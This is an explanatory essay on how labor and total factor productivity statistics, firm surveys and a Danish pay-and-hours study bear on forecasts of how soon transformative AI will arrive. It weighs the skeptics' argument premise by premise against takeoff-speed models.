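# What today's productivity evidence says about how close transformative AI is

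## Productivity, transformative AI and the question between them

Productivity is the amount an economy produces relative to the work and equipment that go into it. Over decades, its growth largely determines how fast living standards can rise, which is why governments measure it. It is also used as evidence in a dispute over how soon artificial intelligence will transform the economy. Some forecasters expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within a few years. Skeptics reply that if AI were that close to transforming the economy, it should already be visibly raising productivity, and that it isn't.

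Both sides can cite striking facts. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, another company, OpenAI, had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives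 in four rich countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms.

Timing explains only part of this contrast. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before either proof existed, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper whose analysis mostly dates from June 2026, also judge the effect on national productivity to be small so far, and they cite the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that AI is speeding up research. Both judgments can be right, depending on what the statistics count and what "transforming the economy" means.

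### What productivity statistics count

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures, gives an example in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* Two firms each dig a mile of trench a day. The first uses ten people digging by hand, and the second uses two people and an excavator. The second firm's labor productivity is five times as high.

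But if the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, both firms spend the same amount to dig a mile. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labor, capital and any other measured inputs combined, so the two firms have equal TFP. If a third firm also has two people and an excavator but digs a mile and a half, its TFP is 50 percent higher than that of the other two. Perhaps it trains or schedules people better, but we can't tell the cause from TFP alone.

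For a whole economy, statisticians work with growth rates. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, gives the calculation:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

The two shares are each input's share of the value of output, and they sum to one. Rearranging the formula shows that labor productivity can rise through TFP growth, more capital per hour worked, or a more skilled and experienced workforce. If capital's share is 0.4 and capital per hour grows by 3 percent in a year, that adds 1.2 percentage points to labor productivity growth, even if TFP does not change. This matters during a boom in data-center construction, because the new equipment may raise labor productivity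 before AI has made any of its users more efficient. TFP does not isolate the effect of AI either, because it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and anything else that statisticians could not count as an input.

Both measures depend on what the accounts record as output, which is roughly the value of goods and services, adjusted for inflation. Mathematicians may value the Riemann proof more than anything else AI has produced, but nobody has to pay for it. The bureau's main productivity figures also leave out general government, households and nonprofit institutions. Statisticians estimate output there mostly from what the workers earn, so productivity figures for these sectors would show little or no growth even if, for example, a ministry halved the time it takes to process a claim.

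American labor productivity outside farming has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947. That period includes the arrival of the computer, which economists class with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Carollo and colleagues think that AI has all three traits and that large, lasting effects on productivity are likely. This claim is much weaker than the one the skeptics dispute. Computers reached nearly every office in the country and long-run productivity growth still averaged about 2 percent, so AI could match their effect while the world economy kept growing at about its usual pace.

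### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organization that was deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. The term roughly means AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted to define it by its consequences so that nobody would have to settle whether a machine was conscious or could do everything a person can. A system that was excellent at science but poor at most other things might qualify.

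*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to" the Industrial Revolution would consist of. Open Philanthropy also had trouble with the phrase. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that transformative AI makes growth ten times faster. The world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five, and annual growth would rise from roughly 3 percent to roughly 32 percent. The factor of ten comes from the historical rise in the growth of world output, from around 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to around 1 percent after 1850.

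Cotra's written definition requires that the software be able to cause this acceleration *assuming* that people use it everywhere it would be profitable to do so. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* drops this condition and restates the definition as AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth rather than a kind of AI. It requires world output in some year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which anyone could check in the economic accounts. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count.

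Other definitions look at what the AI can do. Karnofsky also gave one of these, as a more detailed supplement to the historical comparison. One way to meet it is with AI that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages. Another is with AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms the world. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and examines how long that share would take to rise from 20 percent to 100 percent. Cotra's forecasting work also used a capability definition, based on a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's range of tasks about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. Cotra thought this would be enough, and perhaps more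 than enough, for tenfold growth.

If a company finished such a virtual human tomorrow and priced it at five dollars an hour but had not yet sold any, transformative AI would exist by Karnofsky's jobs test but not by the 130 percent threshold. It would exist by Cotra's original wording if wide use would bring tenfold growth, even though world output would still be growing at its usual 3 percent.

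Under a pure growth definition, then, output statistics measure the thing itself. Under a capability definition they pick up a symptom, which may come late. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* presses this point. Faster growth would be an effect of better AI and would follow it after some delay, so projecting GDP forward to predict AI is like projecting global temperatures forward to predict how much coal and oil people will burn. The essay also imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It might be very consequential in a few hands, and it would replace almost no one at work. (It would fail Karnofsky's jobs test too, on cost.)

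Productivity can be useful evidence about transformative AI even if it is only a symptom. If firms adopt whatever is profitable within a year or two, flat productivity is good evidence that no very capable and affordable AI is available, but if they take twenty years, it is poor evidence of anything about AI. Someone who defines transformative AI by its capabilities therefore needs a view on the speed of adoption before they can learn much from the statistics.

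Even if transformative AI is defined by economic growth, this year's figures can show that world output is not growing by 30 percent, but not, by themselves, that it won't be in five years. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* reports that some skeptics do draw this conclusion, arguing that transformative AI must be more than five years off because otherwise AI would already be adding at least a little to growth. This assumes that AI would start to raise growth years before a transformation, an assumption that needs support whichever definition one prefers.

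### From capability to measured output

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating four questions: what a model can do, whether people use it, whether it saves them time, and whether national output rises. For example, a model might be able to write tax memos even if few accountants use it.

The first kind of evidence concerns what a model *can* do, such as draft a good memo. It includes proofs, test scores and studies of "exposure", which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could handle. Ruan (2026), in a research review titled *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that exposure is a technological possibility and does not predict adoption or job loss. Even if a model can draft the memo, the accountant's firm may not trust it or may not let it use client files.

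If the firm does allow it, the accountant may use it all day or once a month. Carollo and colleagues find that American adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", consisting mostly of subscriptions. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI will count a firm with one subscription the same way as a firm that has completely reorganized around AI.

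Using AI may or may not save time. In the experiments Ruan reviews, AI brought clear gains in professional writing and customer support, especially for less skilled or less experienced workers, but the tasks were bounded and the periods fairly short. An accountant who drafts a memo two hours faster may spend one of those hours checking it.

Whether any statistic changes depends on how the accountant uses the leftover hour. If the accountant takes on another client, output rises. If the hour goes into a longer memo for the same fee, recorded output hardly changes. If the accountant takes a coffee break, labor productivity doesn't change, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts coffee breaks as hours worked. If the accountant goes home early and the firm records the shorter day, labor productivity rises but output doesn't. Ruan cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workers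 took up chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours barely changed.

AI can also raise output in ways other than saving time. The productivity gains that Baslandze and colleagues document came mainly through innovation and demand, and they suspect that the resulting revenue has yet to arrive. But the accountant's case still shows why the Riemann proof and the executives' answers can both be right. The proof is evidence about what a model can do, while the executives were describing what had reached their own firms' results, which happens several steps later.

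It also shows why a disappointing output figure is hard to interpret on its own. The models may be unable to do the work. They may also be able to do it, but few firms use them for it, checking their work takes up the time saved, or the benefit takes a form that the accounts miss. Only the first explanation is directly about how capable AI is, so which one is true matters a great deal to a forecaster who wants to know how close transformative AI is.

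How much of a job AI takes on also matters. Assistance means AI speeds up parts of a job that a person still does and answers for. An accountant who has a chatbot draft a memo, then corrects and signs it, is getting assistance. Full automation of a job means AI does all of its tasks, so output no longer depends on a person's time. A service that took in a client's papers and filed the tax return with no accountant involved would have fully automated the tax preparer's job.

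Karnofsky's jobs test and Cotra's virtual human both describe AI that works without a person's help. The executives in the Baslandze survey usually adopted AI through chatbot subscriptions, which mostly help people do their own work. Skeptics and their critics disagree about how much can be learned about AI that works on its own from the modest returns on AI that assists people.

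## The skeptics' argument, premise by premise

The skeptics' argument has three premises:

1. If AI were close to transforming the economy, very valuable AI would already exist (the precursor premise).
2. If AI that valuable existed, it would already show in measured output (the visibility premise).
3. Measured output shows little or no gain from AI (the null-result premise).

The skeptics conclude that AI is not close to transforming the economy. Their logic is sound, but the words "close" and "already" leave the timing vague. Suppose very valuable AI arrives L years before transformative AI and takes D years to show up in the statistics. If it hasn't shown up yet, transformative AI is more than L − D years away. If L is seven and D is two, flat output today rules out transformative AI for the next five years. But if L is three and D is four, flat output rules out nothing, even though very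 valuable AI still comes first and eventually shows up.

Nobody knows L or D with much precision, so it matters how strong a conclusion the skeptic wants to draw. The strong conclusion is that transformative AI is not near, which might lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that it arrives within five years from 30 percent to 2 percent. The weak conclusion is that the productivity figures make it somewhat less likely to be near, which might lower the same estimate from 30 percent to 25 percent.

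The strong conclusion requires near-certainty about every premise, because three independent premises that are each 80 percent likely have only about a 50 percent chance of all being true. The weak conclusion requires only that visible gains would be more likely today if transformative AI were near than if it were far off.

### Who draws which conclusion

The strong version seems to circulate mainly in conversation. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who rejects it, reports hearing it but doesn't say from whom. Skeptics who publish under their own names tend to be more careful, and they disagree among themselves. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe them as a more eclectic group than the people who expect AI to transform society.

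One of the fullest skeptical cases is The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, which Arjun Ramani, an economics correspondent at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2023. They judge whether AI is transformative by productivity growth, because any list of tasks drawn up in advance might leave out work that turns out to matter. They start from the fact that trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year, even through steam, electricity and computers. They think only strong evidence should make anyone expect something very different.

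Ramani and Wang then go through the hurdles. Robots lag far behind language models. Much of what experts know is not written down where a model could learn it. Laws and politics also keep out technology that already works. London Underground drivers, for example, earn close to twice the national median, although machines that could at least partly replace them have existed for decades. Ramani and Wang want readers to consider these hurdles together because one unsolved problem can hold back everything that depends on it.

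Later progress has weakened the case for some of the technical hurdles. Ramani and Wang thought it significant that OpenAI had no immediate plans to train GPT-5, and they cited a warning that high-quality training text might run out by 2026. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6, and AI has made rapid progress in mathematics. The points about law, politics and physical work have held up better because they never depended on the models' mathematical ability.

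Ramani and Wang's essay in The Gradient draws the weak conclusion, that expectations of explosive growth should be tempered. They explicitly don't rule it out. They looked at bond markets rather than relying on a null result in productivity data, because ChatGPT was less than a year old and there was little such data to examine. People who expect to be much richer soon, or who fear a catastrophe, have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise if investors think transformative AI is coming. Ramani and Wang cite work by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who found that real rates on 10-, 30- and 50-year debt were low. Bond prices can move as soon as expectations do, which avoids the delay in output statistics, but they reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong.

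Economists who expect modest effects often make a different argument. Ramani and Wang cite Eli Dourado, an economist who doubts that AI will revolutionize growth because regulation and complex physical processes hold back housing, energy, transportation and health care. A reader commenting on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a discussion of Dourado's views, points out that this is a claim about AI's effect on the economy, not about how fast AI itself improves. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects on productivity so far, but they don't infer that capable AI is far away.

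### Narayanan and Kapoor's position

The best-known case for slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, such as the large language model, then companies have to build useful products with it, and people have to decide to use them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside summary, lists a last step, diffusion, in which organizations, laws and norms adapt to the technology. Different limits slow each step, and a better model does not remove the limits on the later ones.

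This undermines the visibility premise, even though it can sound like the skeptics' argument. If very capable AI takes decades to change the economy, productivity will be flat for years after a breakthrough as well as before it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In a 2025 guide to their views, published in their newsletter (also called AI as Normal Technology), they say that disappointment with GPT-5 is no reason to adopt their position and that a breakthrough tomorrow would be no reason to abandon it. They expect slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

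The skeptics stress present-day evidence about how people use AI. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. This supports the skeptics' claim that people adopt new capabilities slowly, but it is almost no help in predicting how good the next model will be.

Their position shifted somewhat in 2026, mostly over recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, speeding up its own development. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they had hardly discussed it because they thought the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lay largely outside the technology, so a better design could not remove them. They conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning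 conference, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan also called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its work will include measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement. The three expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their first tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. They still think that human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI changes society. So Narayanan and Kapoor now agree with many of their opponents that AI will be transformative in the historical sense, but disagree about how long it will take.

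Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed position more sharply. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his view of AI research after rapid progress in fields where the answers are easy to check, not because he had found new evidence of productivity gains. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. One can therefore accept the null result and still expect transformative AI soon.

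Even people who expect a longer wait may be far from accepting the strong conclusion. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, still sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts that chance above 50 percent.

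### Why valuable AI should come first

The best support for the precursor premise is that technologies usually work badly before they work well. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. If a company is about to build an AI that can do all of a tax preparer's work, somebody could probably have built one a year or two earlier that handled ordinary returns and failed on the complicated ones. That version would still be worth a lot of money, so companies would have had a strong reason to build it. Christiano argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that by the time anyone has the most powerful AI, weaker systems "will already have radically transformed the world."

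Christiano also proposed a growth test to distinguish this "slow takeoff" from a sudden one. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and doubles over eight years before it doubles over two. AI Impacts, a research group that set out to compare the rule with past growth, requires the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins.

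Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the present rate. A slow takeoff is therefore slow only relative to even faster scenarios, and the researcher Tom Davidson considers the name a misnomer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. In Davidson's model, progress is continuous, but AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

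Someone who expects rapid change can therefore accept the precursor premise, that very valuable AI will come before transformative AI, and think the gap between the two is short. If the gap is three years, and valuable AI takes two years to show up in output, a null result rules out transformative AI for only the next year.

Christiano's test doesn't guarantee a long warning either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and suggests that AI might have no major effect on the total until just before it becomes transformative. In an invented example, AI's part starts at 0.1 percent of world output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. AI then adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 1.4 points in the fifth and 28 points in the tenth. By the tenth year the world economy is growing by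 about 30 percent, enough to meet Open Philanthropy's growth-based definition of transformative AI, though a skeptic looking at the figures five years earlier would have seen a modest effect.

But if AI's part of the economy triples every year, it adds only 0.2 points to growth in the first year and about 35 in the sixth. A skeptic looking five years earlier would probably have found nothing, because 0.2 points is easily lost among ordinary fluctuations in growth. On both paths, output does not double in one year before it has doubled over four, so both count as slow takeoffs. How much warning the statistics give depends heavily on how fast AI's part grows while it is still small.

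Christiano does not draw the skeptics' conclusion. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's present view that the current trajectory carries a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That outcome would be hard to reconcile with the 2018 test unless output took several years to respond. But even when Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in an earlier debate, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

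### What would make each premise false

The precursor premise would be false if AI went from modestly useful to transformative with little in between. This could happen if AI automated AI research inside a few companies and improved enormously before it had done much for anyone else. It could also happen if most of AI's value came from finishing a whole job. An AI that prepared 95 percent of a tax return might save little if an accountant still had to check every line, while one that needed no checking could replace the accountant. AI's economic value could then jump even if its capabilities improved smoothly. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how different assistance is from full automation. It also matters whether people who expected early transformative AI predicted visible gains by now, because the absence of those gains would then count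 against their forecasts.

The visibility premise would be false if very valuable AI could exist for years without affecting the statistics. Firms might need that long to reorganize around it, or its benefits might take forms that nobody pays for. Kokotajlo raises the less familiar possibility that rival powers might keep their best AI research to themselves, so that hardly anyone can buy the technology. Economists can check the premise against Britain's Industrial Revolution by looking at how quickly measured output grew when the transformation was certainly under way.

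The null-result premise is the easiest of the three to test and the most likely to go out of date. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but Carollo and colleagues think this probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread. If AI is responsible for more of the pickup than they think, the premise is already partly false. Firm surveys could also detect gains that the national figures are too coarse to show, and AI companies' revenue can show how much customers are willing to pay before any gain appears in the customers' output. A clear gain would defeat the skeptics' argument as stated, but the case of computers shows that it would not by itself mean transformative AI was near.

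## What national statistics and firm surveys have found

The null-result premise is that measured output shows little or no gain from AI. How strongly a study supports this depends on its precision. Suppose a study estimates that AI changed output per worker by 0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −1 to 1 percent. This is a precise zero, because any average effect was probably small. If the interval instead ran from −10 to 10 percent, AI could have raised output per worker by 8 percent without the study detecting it.

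Most of the evidence on AI and productivity is imprecise. One large Danish study does report a precise estimate of zero effect, but that estimate is for pay and working hours rather than output. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and the largest survey of executives ended in January 2026.

### American productivity since 2019

In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour worked than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The bureau published the 3.6 percent figure on November 5 and may yet raise it, because on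 November 25 a new official estimate raised GDP growth for the same quarter to 4.3 percent (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

Single quarters are a poor guide, though. Annualized growth was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Longer averages are steadier, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in August, gives these:

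| Period | Average annual growth in labor productivity |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |

Annual productivity growth has been about 0.6 percentage points faster since 2019 than in the preceding years. Over six and a half years, this has made output per hour about 4 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. The recent growth rate is normal for the period since 1947.

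American productivity has picked up, so the null-result premise must mean that AI is responsible for little or none of the pickup.

### Whether AI caused the pickup

Carollo and colleagues find AI's impact on productivity hard to discern, especially in national totals, although they see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Their results are too imprecise to show that the overall effect is zero. They think the pickup in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI, but that growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use AI better. Their paper came out in November 2026, but most of the analysis is from June and predates the latest models.

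The dates mostly fit their view of the pickup. The higher average starts in late 2019, about three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, written for the data firm Haver Analytics, Batten instead dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. That start date is only weeks after ChatGPT's launch, which is probably too soon for AI to be the cause, because few firms could have reorganized their work around a chatbot that quickly.

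Productivity growth has also slowed. For the business sector including farms, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 3.0 percent in 2024, 2.2 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. AI improved and spread throughout this period. Anyone who gives AI most of the credit for productivity growth has to explain why growth was faster when fewer people used AI, though something else may have slowed growth and hidden AI's contribution.

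Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (March 2025) reported that many economists hoped productivity growth in 2024, then estimated at 2.7 percent, was the start of an AI-driven boom. One optimist, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, has bet fellow economist Robert Gordon $400 on how much productivity will grow this decade. The figures since 2019 should encourage Brynjolfsson. But the bet depends only on how fast productivity grows, so he could win even if AI contributed little.

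Some of the recent growth may also come from building AI rather than using it. When the bureau first reported the jump in productivity in the third quarter of 2025, Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked it to heavy business investment in AI. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate that software, data centers and related equipment contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, though imports of computer equipment offset much of the gain in some quarters. This spending shows that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not that their customers get more done with it.

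The national figures are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect from AI. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. This raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, though later data brought it back to 2.1. The revision to hours alone changed the average by a third as much as the entire pickup. An AI contribution of 0.2 points a year would be very hard to detect in the total.

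### Industries that use AI most

Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national total, since AI's effects should appear first in the industries where it can do the most work. Soto and colleagues divide American industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Information, finance, and professional and business services are the most exposed, while construction, utilities, transportation, and leisure and hospitality are the least. Manufacturing, retail, and health care are among those in between.

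Labor productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the lead seems to predate generative AI. Soto and colleagues would regard a widening gap as possible early evidence of gains from AI, though they caution that exposed industries might pull ahead for other reasons. Their July 2026 note compares trends on a chart, without margins of error, so it can't rule out a small effect.

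Earlier in the year, Goldman Sachs analysts similarly found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but they found gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). These results are compatible because a 30 percent gain in work that takes up 1 percent of the nation's hours would raise national productivity by only about 0.3 percent.

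*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, provides some evidence on the other side. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the paper estimates its effect indirectly from industry data. In its main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results hold up less well under different assumptions about when AI became pervasive. This is a serious weakness, because without knowing when an industry started to use AI, it is hard to separate AI's effect from whatever else was happening in that industry.

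According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. Its productivity has long grown faster than the rest of the economy's, but the average since 2010 was only 7.7 percent a year. The St. Louis Fed's economists say it "seems possible" that AI is behind the acceleration.

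The sector employs only 1.8 percent of American workers, but it could still affect the national figures. If it accounted for 5 percent of national output, for example, an extra 6 percentage points of productivity growth there would add about 0.3 points to national growth. That contribution would be substantial enough to make the premise that AI has had no effect on the national figures partly false.

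But output per worker also grew unusually fast outside the information sector. On the St. Louis Fed's measure, its long-run average growth for the whole economy is 1.2 percent a year, so the economy and the information sector both grew at about 1.8 times their usual rates. The sector's growth rate rose by many more percentage points, but relative to its own history the increase was no more unusual than the economy's.

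Another problem is that the sector sells AI as well as using it. Data centers have a lot of expensive equipment and few staff, so their output per worker is very high. As more of them open, output per worker in the sector will rise even if nobody in publishing or broadcasting works any faster. The comparison also covers only one year, and the sector's growth may vary a lot from year to year.

### What executives report

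In the largest survey of executives, Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks and a university to put the same questions to nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most respondents were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers.

Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, most often to generate text. The survey's definition of AI also included creating images and using machine learning to process data. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the past three years.

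These answers make a large and widespread effect unlikely, because executives would surely have noticed if AI had raised sales per employee by 20 percent at most firms. But an executive whose sales per employee rose by 3 percent in a year can't easily tell whether AI accounted for half a point of it, since there is no copy of the firm without AI for comparison. The survey's failure to detect an effect therefore doesn't rule out a small one. The three years also include a long period when firms had only the earliest chatbots, and no model released after January 2026 could have influenced the answers.

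The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percent a year. They expected output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percent a year. Economists would consider that gain important, since it would be slightly larger than the whole American pickup since 2019, but it would be tiny compared with the growth that most definitions of transformative AI require.

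The reliability of this forecast is debatable. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of how AI will affect their own firms, but they also warn that extrapolating from the recent past can go badly wrong when a technology is changing so fast. An executive who uses AI for an hour and a half a week knows the firm well but may know little about what next year's models will do. The researchers also surveyed employees, though only in the United States. These employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, whereas the executives expected a fall.

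Executives in another American survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, August 2026), report positive effects on productivity and expect larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. Measured gains are smaller than the ones executives perceive. This need not contradict the four-country survey, since the average effect can be positive even if most firms notice nothing. But executives' impressions can overstate their firms' gains, and impressions that AI has done nothing deserve equal caution.

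The European Central Bank (ECB) compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, rather than asking people to estimate AI's effect. Across all sectors, it found no statistically significant difference in productivity, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). There may still be a gap, but the ECB could not distinguish it from zero. In technology sectors, firms that had adopted AI were more likely to report higher productivity, even if they used it only lightly. The comparison could mislead in either direction, because well-run firms may adopt AI sooner, while struggling firms may adopt it to catch up.

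### Danish pay and hours

The most precise null result comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers about their use of AI in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, software development, teaching, journalism and customer support. Their latest survey, in late 2024, drew responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They matched the responses to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

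They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. For example, if accountants who use chatbots and similar accountants who don't both earned 5 percent more at the end of 2024 than before ChatGPT, the estimated effect is zero. The two groups don't have to start with the same pay, but the method assumes that both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots.

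The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages all center on zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, reached the same conclusion with a tighter bound of 1 percent, according to FlowingData (2025). Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, among people who used chatbots every day, or among those who reported large productivity benefits.

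Light use can't be the whole explanation. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own versions and trained people to use them, 93 percent of workers had used one at work and 28 percent did so daily. Nineteen percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire, dismiss or pay people differently from those that did not, even when they also provided chatbots and training. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations did fall, as it has in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the decline.

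The Danish estimates are a precise zero for earnings and hours, but they leave the effect on productivity open. The researchers had financial data on firms only up to 2022, so they could not check whether output had risen. Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. If an office clerk saves half an hour a day and uses it to process more invoices, the clerk's productivity rises and the employer or its customers benefit. The estimates would still be zero because the clerk's hours and salary stay the same.

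The Danish records are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had not yet changed what users earned or how long they worked. It is reasonable to expect large gains to affect pay or staffing eventually, particularly in Denmark, where firms can hire and fire cheaply and most of the workers in the study negotiate their pay every year. But the records cover only two years, and they contain no evidence about the AI agents of 2026.

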